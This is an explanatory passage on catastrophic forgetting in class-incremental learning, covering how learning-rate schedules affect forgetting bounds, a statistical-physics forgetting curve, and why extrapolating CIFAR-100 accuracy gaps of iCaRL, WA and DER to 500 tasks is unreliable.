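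| Learning rate | Size of the term | From 5 tasks to 50, same steps per task | From 5 tasks to 50, same total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | N × T / 4 | 10 times larger | unchanged |
| Decays within each task, then restarts | (2 − 1/N) × T / 4 | 10 times larger | about 10 times larger |
| Keeps decaying across tasks | [ln(T − 1) + 1/T] / [2N(T − 1)] | 5 times smaller | 2 times larger |

Class-incremental methods usually restart the learning rate for each task, which is the only schedule that makes the term grow in proportion to T in both columns. If the learning rate instead keeps decaying over a fixed total number of steps, the term grows roughly logarithmically, like the gaps in the DER comparison. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the methods in that comparison restart their schedules and replay exemplars.

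Forgetting doesn't necessarily grow with T just because the limit on it does. The gradient-agreement part adds up over all later training and can be positive or negative, so it can outweigh the part in the table. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Zheng and colleagues measured strong positive agreement under a constant learning rate, particularly for the early tasks. They varied the number of epochs, the learning rate and the number of images, but always used ten tasks, so their experiments don't test the dependence on T. For non-convex losses, which real networks have, the effect of restarts on their limit can grow exponentially with the number of later tasks, which makes the limit far too loose to predict forgetting over 50 tasks.

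### A curve that levels off

The statistical-physics theory in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* gives an actual curve instead of a limit. For very wide networks whose tasks are all equally related to one another, the error on the first task after t tasks is approximately

F(t) = F_max × (1 − e^(−(t−1)/τ))

Forgetting rises quickly, slows down and stops at F_max. The time constant τ sets how many tasks that takes.

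The theory can predict forgetting after one further task from two measures of similarity between tasks. The first is how much the features that matter for each task overlap, and the second is how similarly the tasks use those features. Forgetting is twice the difference between these measures. It is worst when tasks rely on the same features but use them in opposite ways, and small when tasks are either very similar or unrelated.

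The long-run behaviour doesn't follow from this first step. Two sequences of tasks can have the same forgetting after one further task and very different forgetting later. Suppose that two sequences both start with an error of 0.10 after one further task, one with τ = 2 and the other with τ = 10:

| | After 1 later task | After 4 later tasks | After 49 later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
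| τ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.04 |

A line fitted to the first few tasks would badly mispredict the sequence that settles faster, and the person fitting it would have no way to tell which sequence they had.

Random splits of CIFAR-100 come fairly close, at least on average, to the assumption of equally related tasks. For plain sequential training, the theory therefore predicts that most forgetting of the first task happens early in a run. This prediction applies to one run as it gets longer, not to dividing the same classes into more tasks, which changes the tasks themselves and leaves each with fewer images. The networks in this part of the theory also have a single numerical output rather than a growing list of classes.

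In the theory, networks with a separate output for each task behave differently. When the tasks are too dissimilar, these networks remember the old tasks perfectly but fail to generalise on the new ones. Accuracy could then be low after a long run with no forgetting, and a curve fitted to the forgetting measure would capture none of the loss in accuracy.

### From 50 tasks to 500

CIFAR-100 has only 100 classes, so it can't be split into 500 tasks with different classes. A 500-task run needs another dataset, with a different final test, a different joint-training bound and, usually, a different network. A slope from CIFAR-100 would therefore have to hold on a different benchmark as well as at ten times as many tasks.

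Even if the gaps could be extrapolated to 500 tasks, the result would depend on the formula. The table extends three curves to 500 tasks, each drawn through a method's gaps at 5 and 50 tasks. For every tenfold increase in tasks, the logarithmic curve adds the same number of points to the gap, and the power law multiplies the gap by the same factor. The straight line adds the same number of points for each task.

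| Method | Gap at 50 tasks | Logarithm at 500 | Power law at 500 | Straight line at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 25.7 | 42.1 | 71.1 | 189.7 |
| WA | 17.4 | 27.3 | 40.0 | 115.7 |
| DER without pruning | 9.3 | 15.1 | 24.2 | 66.6 |

Two of the straight-line figures are impossible, since a gap can't exceed 100 points. The power law and the logarithm give forecasts for iCaRL that differ by 29 points. The logarithm fits the measured points at 10 and 20 tasks better, with a largest error of 1.2 points compared with 3.2 for the power law, but that is weak evidence for a forecast so far outside the data. If a method's gap levels off, as UCIR's and PODNet's seem to, all three forecasts are too high.

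A smooth formula also can't predict when a method will run out of exemplar memory or free parameters. A fixed store of 2,000 exemplars holds only two images per class once there are 1,000 classes, and BiC collapsed on CIFAR-100 when it had nearly that few. CLARE would have practically no free parameters left after 500 tasks. Most of SD-LoRA's decline on ImageNet-R came after 20 tasks, so its early slope didn't predict the later decline even within the measured range.

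On CIFAR-100 itself, the fits might reasonably be extrapolated to 100 tasks, which gives a gap of about 30 points for iCaRL. That is probably an overestimate, because the same kind of extrapolation overshot at 50 tasks. With 100 tasks, each task has only one class, which breaks the training loss of several methods, so the curve may jump there.

Only the flat curve of analytic learners such as ACIL can be extrapolated from 50 tasks to 500, because it is derived algebraically, not fitted to data. It holds only when the backbone is frozen and the first task stays the same, so it doesn't extend to equal splits, where the first task shrinks as tasks are added, unless the backbone was pretrained.
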